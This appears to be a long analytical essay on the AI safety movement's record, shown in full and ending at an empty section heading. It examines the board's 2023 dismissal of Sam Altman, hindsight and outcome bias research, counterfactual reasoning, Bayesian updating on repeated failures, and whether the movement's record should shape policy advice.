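Two of the four votes against Altman came from the movement, too few to remove anyone from a six-member board. The initiative seems to have come from people who worked for Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that a starting point was Sutskever approaching her in confidence. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He told lawyers that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when the three earlier directors left. One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

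Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The two had talked about removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Keach Hagey's Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025) and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) also give Sutskever and Murati the main roles. Hao reports that Sutskever told the directors he didn't think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI.

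The phrase "AI safety coup" also fits badly with the review OpenAI had promised, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that a loss of trust between the directors and Altman caused the dismissal, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances did not. Trust and safety can't be separated completely here, because some of the directors' complaints were about what Altman had told people about safety checks. But nobody has shown that the directors wanted to stop OpenAI from building AGI.

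Critics have better evidence in the merger proposal that followed the dismissal. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles and the talks quickly ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but none of the other directors opposed it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

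OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to link Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky. The lawyer also raised an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

The board's talks with Anthropic can reasonably be defended. OpenAI's charter envisaged that the company might one day stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, and with executives threatening to leave, the board had to consider every option. But the directors had just removed the chief executive without explaining why, and a day or so later they were discussing whether to hand the company to his former colleagues, which would have looked like a plot to anyone already inclined to suspect one.

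The movement therefore deserves some of the blame, but less than Khosla or Semafor gave it. Effective altruists cast half the votes to dismiss Altman, and one of them, Toner, was the director most willing to risk the company. Lovely pointed out that the other two votes came from men with top jobs at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. D'Angelo, one of those two, should have made up for any lack of boardroom experience among the others, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain the board's failure.

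### The case for removing Altman

Nobody has identified a single act by Altman so bad that any board would have dismissed him for it. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Mowshowitz similarly says that the lies in the New Yorker's evidence aren't conclusive individually but form a clear pattern together.

The best-supported example concerns the safety review that an internal OpenAI board conducted on new models before release. According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip this review, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth. She also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief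 says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

In other examples, Altman kept information from the directors. Toner said in a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. The New Yorker investigation adds two more examples, and Mowshowitz discusses both. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning this, and McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting. Years earlier, Altman had also privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down if both of them thought he should. All three confirm an understanding of this kind, though Altman disputes how the magazine described it. The board was alarmed to learn of it, since the decision was supposed to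 belong to the directors.

In an older dispute, Karnofsky objected that the deal creating OpenAI's for-profit arm undervalued the nonprofit. According to the New Yorker, he voted against it, but his vote was recorded as an abstention after a lawyer warned that a dissent might attract investigators. OpenAI denies this and says the minutes and several employees' memories show that he abstained.

This testimony may not be fully reliable. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, and Toner and McCauley were defending the most controversial decision of their careers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, swore in 2025 that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company, but Fortune (2025) noted that Markov had moved to Anthropic. The witnesses are also less independent than their number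 suggests, because Sutskever took much of his memo from Murati.

On the other side, Sutskever had a financial reason to be kind to Altman, since he still owned OpenAI shares when he gave his deposition and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Dario Amodei had reached much the same view of Altman while working for him, years before Sutskever wrote his memo. Altman testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", but that doesn't explain why so many people who worked closely with him came to think otherwise.

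A board can dismiss a chief executive who hasn't committed a crime. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, a nonprofit's directors couldn't accept that conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's expert, at $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained. But his standard seems right for OpenAI. Its outside directors didn't work there, so they could control the company only if its chief executive told them the truth. McCauley said that they "had real doubts" about whether Altman was doing so.

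WilmerHale's lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Even the review most favourable to Altman therefore left open the possibility that a reasonable board could dismiss him. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake", because the lawyers looked for possible crimes instead of examining whether Altman was honest, and because nobody published a full report. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, had no reason to doubt their independence.

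So the directors had good reason to remove him if someone better could take over. Sutskever has become less sure of that. He said in 2025 that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at getting and using power, and that a saint would find it very hard to get there. He compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians". If he is right, removing Altman might have gained less than the directors hoped.

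### How the directors went about it

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". WilmerHale's lawyers found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman answer their concerns. Nadella, who thought someone on the board should have called him first, told the jury it was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

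The deposition shows how little Sutskever had checked his claims. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham disputes such accounts. Sutskever also wrote, based on what Murati told him, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't checked this with Brockman, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

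Even the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo was second-hand. In 2023 Sutskever thought he knew whether Altman had supported a safety review for the model, but he later realised that he hadn't known, and he didn't know whether the review had taken place. His memo suggested several colleagues the directors could talk to, but he never discussed with the directors whether anyone should follow this up. The accusations may still be true, and Murati has since repeated under oath the one about the safety review. But the directors needed evidence that would stand up to hostile scrutiny, because they were about to remove the best-known man in their industry.

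The directors who removed Altman couldn't safely have spent three months on an inquiry, because they needed secrecy and their majority was fragile. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors, because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He may well have been right. Every extra person they questioned could have warned Altman. Altman had discussed getting Toner off the board, and Sutskever had supported this at least once. If she had left and one director friendly to Altman had joined, they would have lost their majority.

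After the directors fired Altman on Friday afternoon, they had nothing left to keep from him, but they still explained almost nothing. Nadella couldn't get a clear answer from them and was left wondering about "jealousies". McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". The employees heard only one side of the story, from Altman, whom they knew.

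Hagey offers a partial explanation. She reports that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them much of their most detailed evidence. They had also been counting on her to keep the staff calm. But they had made their most important source the public face of the new leadership without making sure she would support their decision, and within two days she was working for Altman's return.

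The four directors also misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". But the company was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Even directors with no board experience could have foreseen that employees who were about to become rich would object. Sutskever, unlike the other three, worked with these employees every day, so this error is hard to attribute to effective altruism.

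Toner's remark about the company's destruction was a different kind of mistake. A nonprofit with a duty to humanity can't promise to preserve its business in all circumstances, and Sutskever agreed that she might be right in some extreme case, but he thought she was definitely wrong about that weekend. She was also speaking to executives who were deciding whether to stay and had seen no evidence that such a case had arisen.

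The board did not handle the dismissal competently, and hardly anyone who took part now claims otherwise. The directors seem to have meant well. Taylor told reporters in 2024 that WilmerHale's review had found that they acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

### Vindication and silence

Aaronson reported in 2024 that many people thought OpenAI's plan to escape its nonprofit's control had "100% vindicated" the old board. He added that it was a shame the directors hadn't managed to explain their concerns clearly at the time.

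The restructuring is weaker evidence for the directors than it first seemed. Under the plan that OpenAI eventually carried out in October 2025, the nonprofit kept formal control and about 26 percent of the company, a stake that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury was worth about $200 billion. Altman said in court that he helped to build an "extremely large charity". Critics can answer that almost the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, which makes the nonprofit's control look rather theoretical. Besides, the directors dismissed Altman because, they said, he wasn't candid with them, and not because he wanted to restructure OpenAI.

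The better test of whether the directors were vindicated is what people have since learned about Altman's candour, and most of it supports them. The evidence includes Murati's testimony, Markov's declaration and accounts of how OpenAI handled its July 2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to alignment research. Four people who worked on or closely with the alignment team told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 percent. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, he admitted only that he could have handled one dispute with a director "with more grace and care".

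But a stronger case against Altman makes the directors' silence harder to excuse. Saying little would at least have been prudent if their reasons were weak, but they had a 52-page memo and a chief technology officer who agreed with much of it, and they gave the public one vague sentence. Toner and McCauley were blunter four months later, after they had lost their seats. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes their joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

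It's less certain that an explanation would have kept the staff. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman best, having put it together, and both signed Monday's letter asking for his return. Sutskever said he signed to stop the company from being destroyed, and he hadn't changed his mind about Altman's honesty. Evidently someone could believe every accusation in the memo and still conclude that Altman had to return.

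Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a similar reason. According to a trial report on the site SarkariForms, she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter's 700 signatures therefore overstate how many people trusted Altman, though nobody knows by how much. Colleagues who had never seen evidence against him may simply have liked him. An explanation on Friday might have prevented the panic, but by Monday, when Microsoft was offering jobs, it would probably have come too late.

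The failure set back people who wanted OpenAI to be careful. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved both of the teams that worked on long-term risks, including her own, and she left. That might have happened under the old board too, but the old board would have been better placed to object.

### Whether any board could have won

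Altman has called his survival a failure of governance. On a podcast that Musk's lawyer brought up at the trial, he said that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider. In court he clarified that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is formally accurate, but the directors took him back only because they were losing the company.

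The board's legal power covered only the chief executive's job. OpenAI's value lay in its employees, its models and its access to computing power, most of which Microsoft could replace or already had a claim on. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He later told a jury that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in what OpenAI was building if the company had collapsed. During the crisis he tried to hire Altman and Brockman to keep them from going to Google or Musk, or from starting another company.

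Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to quit believable. Workers who quit over a boss's dismissal usually risk their salaries and the project they care about. OpenAI's staff could expect to keep both at Microsoft, working under Altman for a richer owner, with no nonprofit board above him. The directors could prevent this only by giving in. Jurors also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed who should join the new board, so the main investor had a say in choosing directors meant to be independent of investors.

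A better-prepared board would still have had a real chance of succeeding. It could have checked the memo's main claims with two or three people, found a successor who was committed to the decision, called Nadella an hour before the announcement, and published a few examples of what Altman had done. This would not have taken months. If Murati had firmly supported the directors and some of the evidence had been public, many employees might have waited to see what happened. Microsoft might have waited too, since it cared more about stability than about keeping Altman.

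To win, the directors would have needed almost everything to go right, and even then they might have kept control of only a much smaller OpenAI while Altman rebuilt the rest elsewhere. For someone who fears fast AI progress, that might have been worse than leaving him in place. The nonprofit board looked powerful because nobody had yet tried to use it against a popular founder during a boom. For six years, people from the movement had regarded seats on that board as one of their best safeguards, but they seem never to have asked what would happen if the staff and the main investor refused to obey it.

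Jaan Tallinn told Semafor during the crisis that it showed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes motivated by effective altruism, and that the world shouldn't rely on them to work as intended. Two years earlier he had led the first investment round in Anthropic, which has its own voluntary scheme, a trust meant to keep the company to its mission.

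## Bad results or bad judgment

If OpenAI's employees had accepted Altman's dismissal, people would probably now praise the directors for their courage, even though the decision, the memo and the poor preparation would have been the same. Critics who cite the dismissal as a sign of bad judgment are therefore partly judging how 700 other people reacted. Assessments of the rest of the record have a similar problem, because everyone who makes them already knows what OpenAI and Anthropic became.

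### How knowing the result changes the verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was once you know how it turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked students to read about an unfamiliar conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimate how likely each of four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. According to the LessWrong page *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff divided the students into five groups. He told each of four groups that a different ending had occurred, so most of these students heard something false, and he told the fifth group nothing.

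Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British about a 34 percent chance of victory. Those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. Students gave a higher probability to whatever ending they had heard, whether or not it was true. The ending they heard also affected which facts in the passage they thought mattered.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this experiment, one of them from 2025, and one success. In the successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues found the effect among 890 people. By 2012, more than 800 papers had dealt with hindsight bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so the bias is very probably real. But the exact size of Fischhoff's effect is not reliable.

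Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people predict future results. People who learned the first result of a scientific study were more confident that later trials would repeat it than people who had only imagined that result. The average effect among the 608 participants was 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Someone who has watched one bet on an AI company go wrong may likewise be too sure that the next one will.

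Landau-Taylor may be right that the movement's results were "entirely predictable", but they would seem so to him in hindsight even if they weren't. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who underestimate how much they had to learn can see the past as unsurprising yet keep being surprised by what happens next.

Outcome bias bears more directly on the critics' third premise. It means rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when you know exactly what the odds were. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a list of medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead.

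The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, a good result added 0.7 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

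The fifth experiment is the most relevant to lawmakers because it was about whom to trust. Each of 111 students decided whether to let another student make choices for both of them, with $20 each at stake. In one version, the other student drew cards, winning on red and losing on black, first from a deck with an unknown mix of the two colors and then from an ordinary deck. Of the 29 students who read that the other student had won twice, 13 became more willing to hand over the next decision and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

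But the student who lost had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from an unknown deck is a reason to switch and drawing a red one is a reason to stay. People stopped trusting the better decision-maker because of bad luck.

The effect on trust isn't always large. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey had students predict doctors' future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and a bad result lowered the prediction by only about three points.

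The original experiments were small, but the main finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, presented the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that judged the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings more than failure lowers them.

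Most of these participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought the result *should* count. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and they showed the bias too. A politician who judges the AI safety movement by its results is probably doing what most voters would do.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the doctor knew, so the result gave them no further evidence about the doctor's judgment. Outside a laboratory, we rarely know what decision-makers knew, and a bad result is some evidence that they ignored a warning or never looked for one. Baron and Hershey say this matters most when decision-makers have a reason to mislead the people evaluating them. Results should therefore count for more in judging OpenAI's old board, which gave the public one vague sentence of explanation, than in judging Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, because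 anyone can read Open Philanthropy's case for the grant.

### Judging decisions by what people knew

One can judge a decision *ex ante*, by what people could have known when they made it, rather than by its results. For the disputed decisions, that means asking what information was available, who objected, and whether anyone answered the objections.

The grant looks like worse judgment than the founding of OpenAI. Alexander's 2015 warning about OpenAI's openness got a serious reply within weeks, though only in a private email. Hoffman's 2017 warning that OpenAI would take away DeepMind's safe lead got replies from other readers, but Open Philanthropy never discussed a race in its published reasons for the grant. This omission would have been a gap in the reasoning even if OpenAI had gone bankrupt in 2018.

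RLHF does somewhat better. Its defenders had an answer to Habryka's warning about its commercial value. They seem to have been wrong, but they said what their decision depended on, so others could check it later.

The people who backed Anthropic in 2021 deserve less leniency than those who backed OpenAI in 2015 or 2017. By 2021, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's money, so Anthropic's backers had a recent example of a careful company changing under commercial pressure. They may still have been right to try again, but a sensible investor would have asked for firmer promises the second time.

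The directors kept their plan to dismiss Altman secret, so nobody outside a very small group could object. They had good reasons for secrecy, but it meant they didn't hear from someone who would have asked about the share sale. Judged by what they could have known at the time, their preparation deserves much more criticism than their decision to remove him.

A decision can also be bad by this standard despite turning out well. Even if Anthropic makes AI safer overall, its early investors will still have failed to get its supposed promise about second-best models in writing.

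Hindsight can also distort attempts to judge a decision by what was known at the time. Anyone who searches the old arguments in 2026 knows which warnings to look for, much as Fischhoff's students knew which facts to call relevant. People now remember Hoffman's warning about a race, but in 2017 he thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had nothing to do with superintelligence. If Open Philanthropy had accepted his main view and refused the grant, it would have made what many people now consider the right decision, but for a reason that turned out to be wrong.

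### "It would have happened anyway"

Even if everyone agreed on what people knew, they would still have to estimate what difference each decision made. Defenders of the movement's decisions often say that AI companies would have found the money, the method or the staff somewhere else. That may be true, but by the same reasoning, much of the good those decisions did might also have happened without them.

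Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of research does 100 units of harm by speeding up AI and 60 units of good by making it better behaved, and that there was a 90 percent chance someone else would have done the same work at the same time. The researcher is then responsible for 10 units of expected harm and 6 of expected good, so the work was still a mistake, though a smaller one. Someone who discounts only the harm gets 10 units of harm and 60 of good, and wrongly concludes that the work was well worth doing.

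In the replies to *What just happened?*, one reader called this "a kind of accounting fraud". Another answered that even a company that refused to race would need models about as good as its rivals' to affect safety. That explains why a careful company might build such models, but it doesn't justify leaving part of the harm out of the total.

Counting harm and good in the same way can still mean discounting them by different amounts for what would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy's money was fairly easy to replace, since OpenAI could have raised more elsewhere, but a director who cared about AI safety may have been harder to replace. A defender can therefore say that the grant did little harm and some good, provided he compares both with the same alternative, an OpenAI with somebody else's money and somebody else on the board. This defense is harder to make for RLHF, because if companies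 were certain to develop it once it became commercially important, as Christiano believes, they would have got most of its safety benefits at the same time.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming the movement for the whole chatbot boom while treating the fairly good behaviour of today's models as something any developer would have wanted. Marks objected that Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero, and Ngo answered that most of the good news was luck. He may be right, but then luck should also explain some of the bad news.

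Comparing a decision with its alternative works best when other people's actions don't depend on that decision, but in AI they often do. Suppose three companies are each about to release the first popular chatbot. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference because the other two are close behind. By that reasoning, none of them caused the AI boom, even though all three together could have delayed it.

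In 2022, people worried about AI worked on ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and the first Claude, and many of them justified their work by pointing to the other projects. *What just happened?* calls this "a colossal coordination failure". Google also had LaMDA, so it is less certain that a joint delay would have lasted long.

Ngo's remedy is to choose as if many other people will choose the same way. But one of his readers applied that rule and got the opposite answer. He imagined that everyone who worried about extinction had stayed away from AI companies for the past 15 years. Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have worked on AI, only more slowly. When the danger came close, campaigners would have had no worried chief executives to quote and would have gone to senators as complete outsiders. Ngo would have to show that this picture is wrong, which would again require guessing what would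 have happened.

People also disagree about what to compare the movement with. One reader thought it plausible that the movement had held alignment back compared with an obvious alternative, in which its members refused to work on capabilities and built up safety organisations outside the companies. Another replied that this was an odd way to accuse people of achieving the opposite of their goal. By the same reasoning, he said, effective altruists have made life worse for farm animals, because more of them could have worked on animal welfare and fewer on the distant future. He thought the fair comparison was with a world without the movement, and that alignment was further along in ours. Both comparisons make sense, but a movement that did better than nothing may still not have chosen the best strategy it had.

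No one can measure the effect very precisely, either. One reader thought the movement had brought AI forward by two to four years at most, while Christiano put his own contribution at a few days. Both could be right, since one figure is for a whole movement and the other is for one person, but there is no accepted method for finding out. As Ngo says, defenders of the overhang argument can always imagine a world that would have been worse than this one.

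### Ngo's case for judging the excuses

Ngo thinks that neither he nor almost anyone else in the movement can make these calculations reliably, and he would rather look at how people argued. In the replies to *What just happened?*, he proposed that when someone defends a decision with a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate, others should assume the defence is a rationalisation. He would make exceptions for people who have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by openly criticising their boss's research strategy.

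He looks for signs such as whether people said what they were comparing their work with, and whether they reconsidered after ChatGPT. He complains that the first version of Christiano's defence of RLHF didn't mention ChatGPT.

He is also suspicious of long chains of justification, because each extra step makes it easier to justify something you already wanted to do. Christiano's early theoretical work addressed the hard parts of alignment directly. RLHF was meant to make more work of that kind possible, and Amodei's larger models were meant to make work like RLHF possible. Each step had an argument behind it, but by the end people were counting training a bigger language model as a contribution to safety.

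The main objection is that motives are at least as hard to judge as counterfactuals. Ngo, for example, later withdrew his post's claim about Amodei and the scaling laws paper. When a reader asked how he knew, Ngo said he had no inside information and had inferred it because Amodei led the work. Ngo got this wrong even though he knew Amodei's company and many of the people involved, so a member of Congress would have little chance of judging such motives correctly.

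Several readers offered explanations that didn't involve self-deception. One thought the movement disagreed about difficult questions, such as whether AI systems will end up doing most of the work on alignment. Someone who expects them to can sincerely mind faster progress less. Another pointed out that Ngo has incentives too, since his criticism of the movement has won him considerable status. Ngo partly accepts this, and has said that people should be more sceptical of him because he recommends giving up money and prestige after getting plenty of both from OpenAI.

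Rationalisation is also often hard to identify without the weighing of benefits and harms that Ngo wants to avoid. To show that an argument was only an excuse, a critic usually has to show that an honest person would have rejected it, and for that he needs some idea of those benefits and harms. The reader who raised this objection made one exception, for people whose arguments change too much over time to be sincere.

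Changes of argument seem to me the most useful part of Ngo's approach, because outsiders can check them without knowing anyone's motives. For example, Altman planned chip factories after he had talked of reducing the hardware overhang, and Anthropic moved to the frontier. People may change their argument because they have honestly learned something, but then they can publicly explain what changed their minds. If they don't, others have a fair reason to trust them less.

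### How far four failures should move you

An example with made-up numbers shows how much bad results alone should change someone's mind. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a group's judgment is poor. They assume that a group with poor judgment gets bad results from 70 percent of its big decisions, and that a group with good judgment still gets them from 50 percent because big decisions about AI are hard.

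A bad result is then 1.4 times as likely if the group's judgment is poor than if it is good (0.7 divided by 0.5). Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, you multiply the odds by that ratio. If the odds of poor judgment start even, one bad result raises them to 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 58 percent (1.4 ÷ 2.4). Four independent bad results raise them to about 3.84 to 1 (1.4 multiplied by itself four times), or a probability of about 79 percent.

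But the movement's failures aren't independent. Helping DeepMind, funding OpenAI and backing Anthropic all followed from the idea that careful people should lead the development of AI. If that idea was wrong, all three were likely to go badly, even if people carried them out sensibly. Four bad results from a single idea count almost as one, so the probability rises only to about 58 percent.

The right figure for the movement is probably in between. Altman's dismissal was an attempt to restrain a company, so it looks like a separate result. Two independent bad results would give about 66 percent. People who repeat a bet after seeing it fail also give new evidence about their judgment, because they had a chance to learn. This applies more to Anthropic's backers than to OpenAI's.

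The answer also depends heavily on the assumed chances of a bad result. Each row here starts from even odds:

| Chance of a bad result if judgment is poor | Chance if judgment is good | Probability of poor judgment after one bad result | After four independent bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 55% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 70% | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 99% |

The top row is roughly what Karnofsky's hits-based giving implies. If nine grants in ten achieve nothing even when a funder chooses well, four failures are almost no evidence of bad judgment. The bottom row fits a critic who counts only decisions that made the world more dangerous as bad results. Careful people should rarely make such decisions, so four independent cases would be close to proof of bad judgment. Much of the dispute over the movement's record is implicitly about which row applies.

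The conclusion also depends on the starting point, so two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. With the original 70 and 50 percent, someone who begins with a 20 percent suspicion of poor judgment reaches 49 percent after four independent failures, while someone who begins at 80 percent reaches 94.

### The decisions nobody lists

The example also assumes that someone has counted the good results. Under the same assumptions, a good result has a probability of 0.3 if judgment is poor and 0.5 if it is good, so each one multiplies the odds of poor judgment by 0.6. Adding two good results to the four independent bad ones lowers the probability of poor judgment from 79 percent to 58 percent. A critic who leaves out two successes can therefore make the record look much worse, even if everything the critic says is true.

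People remember failures partly because reporters can describe their consequences, while a decision to hold back leaves nothing to describe. Jan Kulveit of ACS, the group that kept quiet about ways to improve language models, complained in the replies to *What just happened?* that restraint earns almost no credit. He thinks this still holds even though ACS's funding has improved since the start of 2026.

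He gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is widely admired in the movement because he joined OpenAI, left on principle and warned the public about it. A Kokotajlo with better foresight might never have joined, and then few people would have heard of him. Another reader added that outsiders usually can't tell people who refused to work at an AI company from people who couldn't have got a job there.

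Other cases of restraint have become known only by accident. Ngo understands that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, more than a year before it became common. She didn't publicise it widely because she was worried about speeding up AI. An OpenAI researcher says he pushed hard for EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, to keep quiet about the same technique.

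The OpenAI researcher is no longer sure that his effort made any difference, or that he would do it again. His doubt is reasonable, since other people published the technique anyway. The movement's defenders can't dismiss its harms as things that would have happened anyway while claiming full credit for restraint that delayed something by a few months.

Even restraint can later look like a mistake. One reader thought that Anthropic's decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT might be among the most consequential in the history of AI safety, because Anthropic could have had the most popular chatbot and more political influence. Another wished that Anthropic had released it. So two people who both care about safety might judge the same decision differently.

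Restraint is hard to reward fairly because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept it secret. One reader suggested that researchers publish a hash of each idea, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing by itself but can later prove the text existed. Someone who had considered doing this replied that proving you had a *good* version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which is too much work for something you don't intend to use. Another reader suggested concentrating on blame for harmful acts, which at least leave evidence.

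The decisions missing from the record don't all reflect well on the movement. Small organisations can fail without any journalist noticing, and funders seldom advertise grants that achieved nothing. The famous episodes may also deserve the most attention because they were the largest. If a funder makes a hundred sensible small grants and one grant that speeds up a dangerous technology, its judgment is usually good, but the small grants don't make up for the harmful one.

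Nobody has an agreed list of the movement's decisions, successful or not, so any count of its failures depends on who is counting. A fairer count would use a rule chosen before anyone looked at the results, such as including every AI grant above a certain size or every board seat that someone from the movement accepted. People who didn't know how the decisions turned out could then rate the original reasoning. That wouldn't be possible for OpenAI, where the outcome is too well known, but it could work for lesser-known grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, required its staff to write down in advance how a grant might go wrong, so it may already have much of the material in its files.

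## Whether the record carries over to policy advice

Even if a fair count showed that most of the movement's big decisions were poor, a senator could apply that finding to a bill only if the same people made those decisions and are recommending the bill, and if advising on a law takes much the same skill as choosing an AI company to fund. Much of the movement's advice fails at least one of these conditions, though some meets both.

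### Who made the decisions and who gives the advice

Dario Amodei made some of the most important decisions in the movement's record and now gives some of the most influential policy advice. Paul Christiano had a part in several of those decisions and later worked for the government on testing models. Anyone who thinks the decisions were bad has a fair reason to examine both men's advice more closely.

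Some people who fear AI oppose Anthropic, the company Amodei built. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026) is a fair summary of its contents. Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI. The decision to back Anthropic is a poor reason to distrust people who publicly condemn the company. But the two groups overlap, since Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, also co-founded the institute.

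Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the issue from outside the movement. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent, as Alexander recounts. Bengio began campaigning the same year. Both men did far more to make modern AI possible than anyone at Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI listed Bengio as an adviser when it launched in 2015, so their own records are also open to criticism. But neither chose the movement's grants or sat on OpenAI's board.

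Many insiders agree with the critics about the record, as the 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* show. The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Asked about the movement's big mistakes, nine said it relied too much on abstract theory, eight called it insular and six complained about its messaging. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

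These numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. Five people criticized the companies' existence, but the other twelve didn't necessarily support it. The question also invited complaints, so the answers don't show how people would weigh the mistakes against the successes. Still, Gleave thinks the record may be harmful and also wants independent audits and more testing of AI systems, so he evidently doesn't think the first opinion undermines the second.

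### How far outside researchers agree

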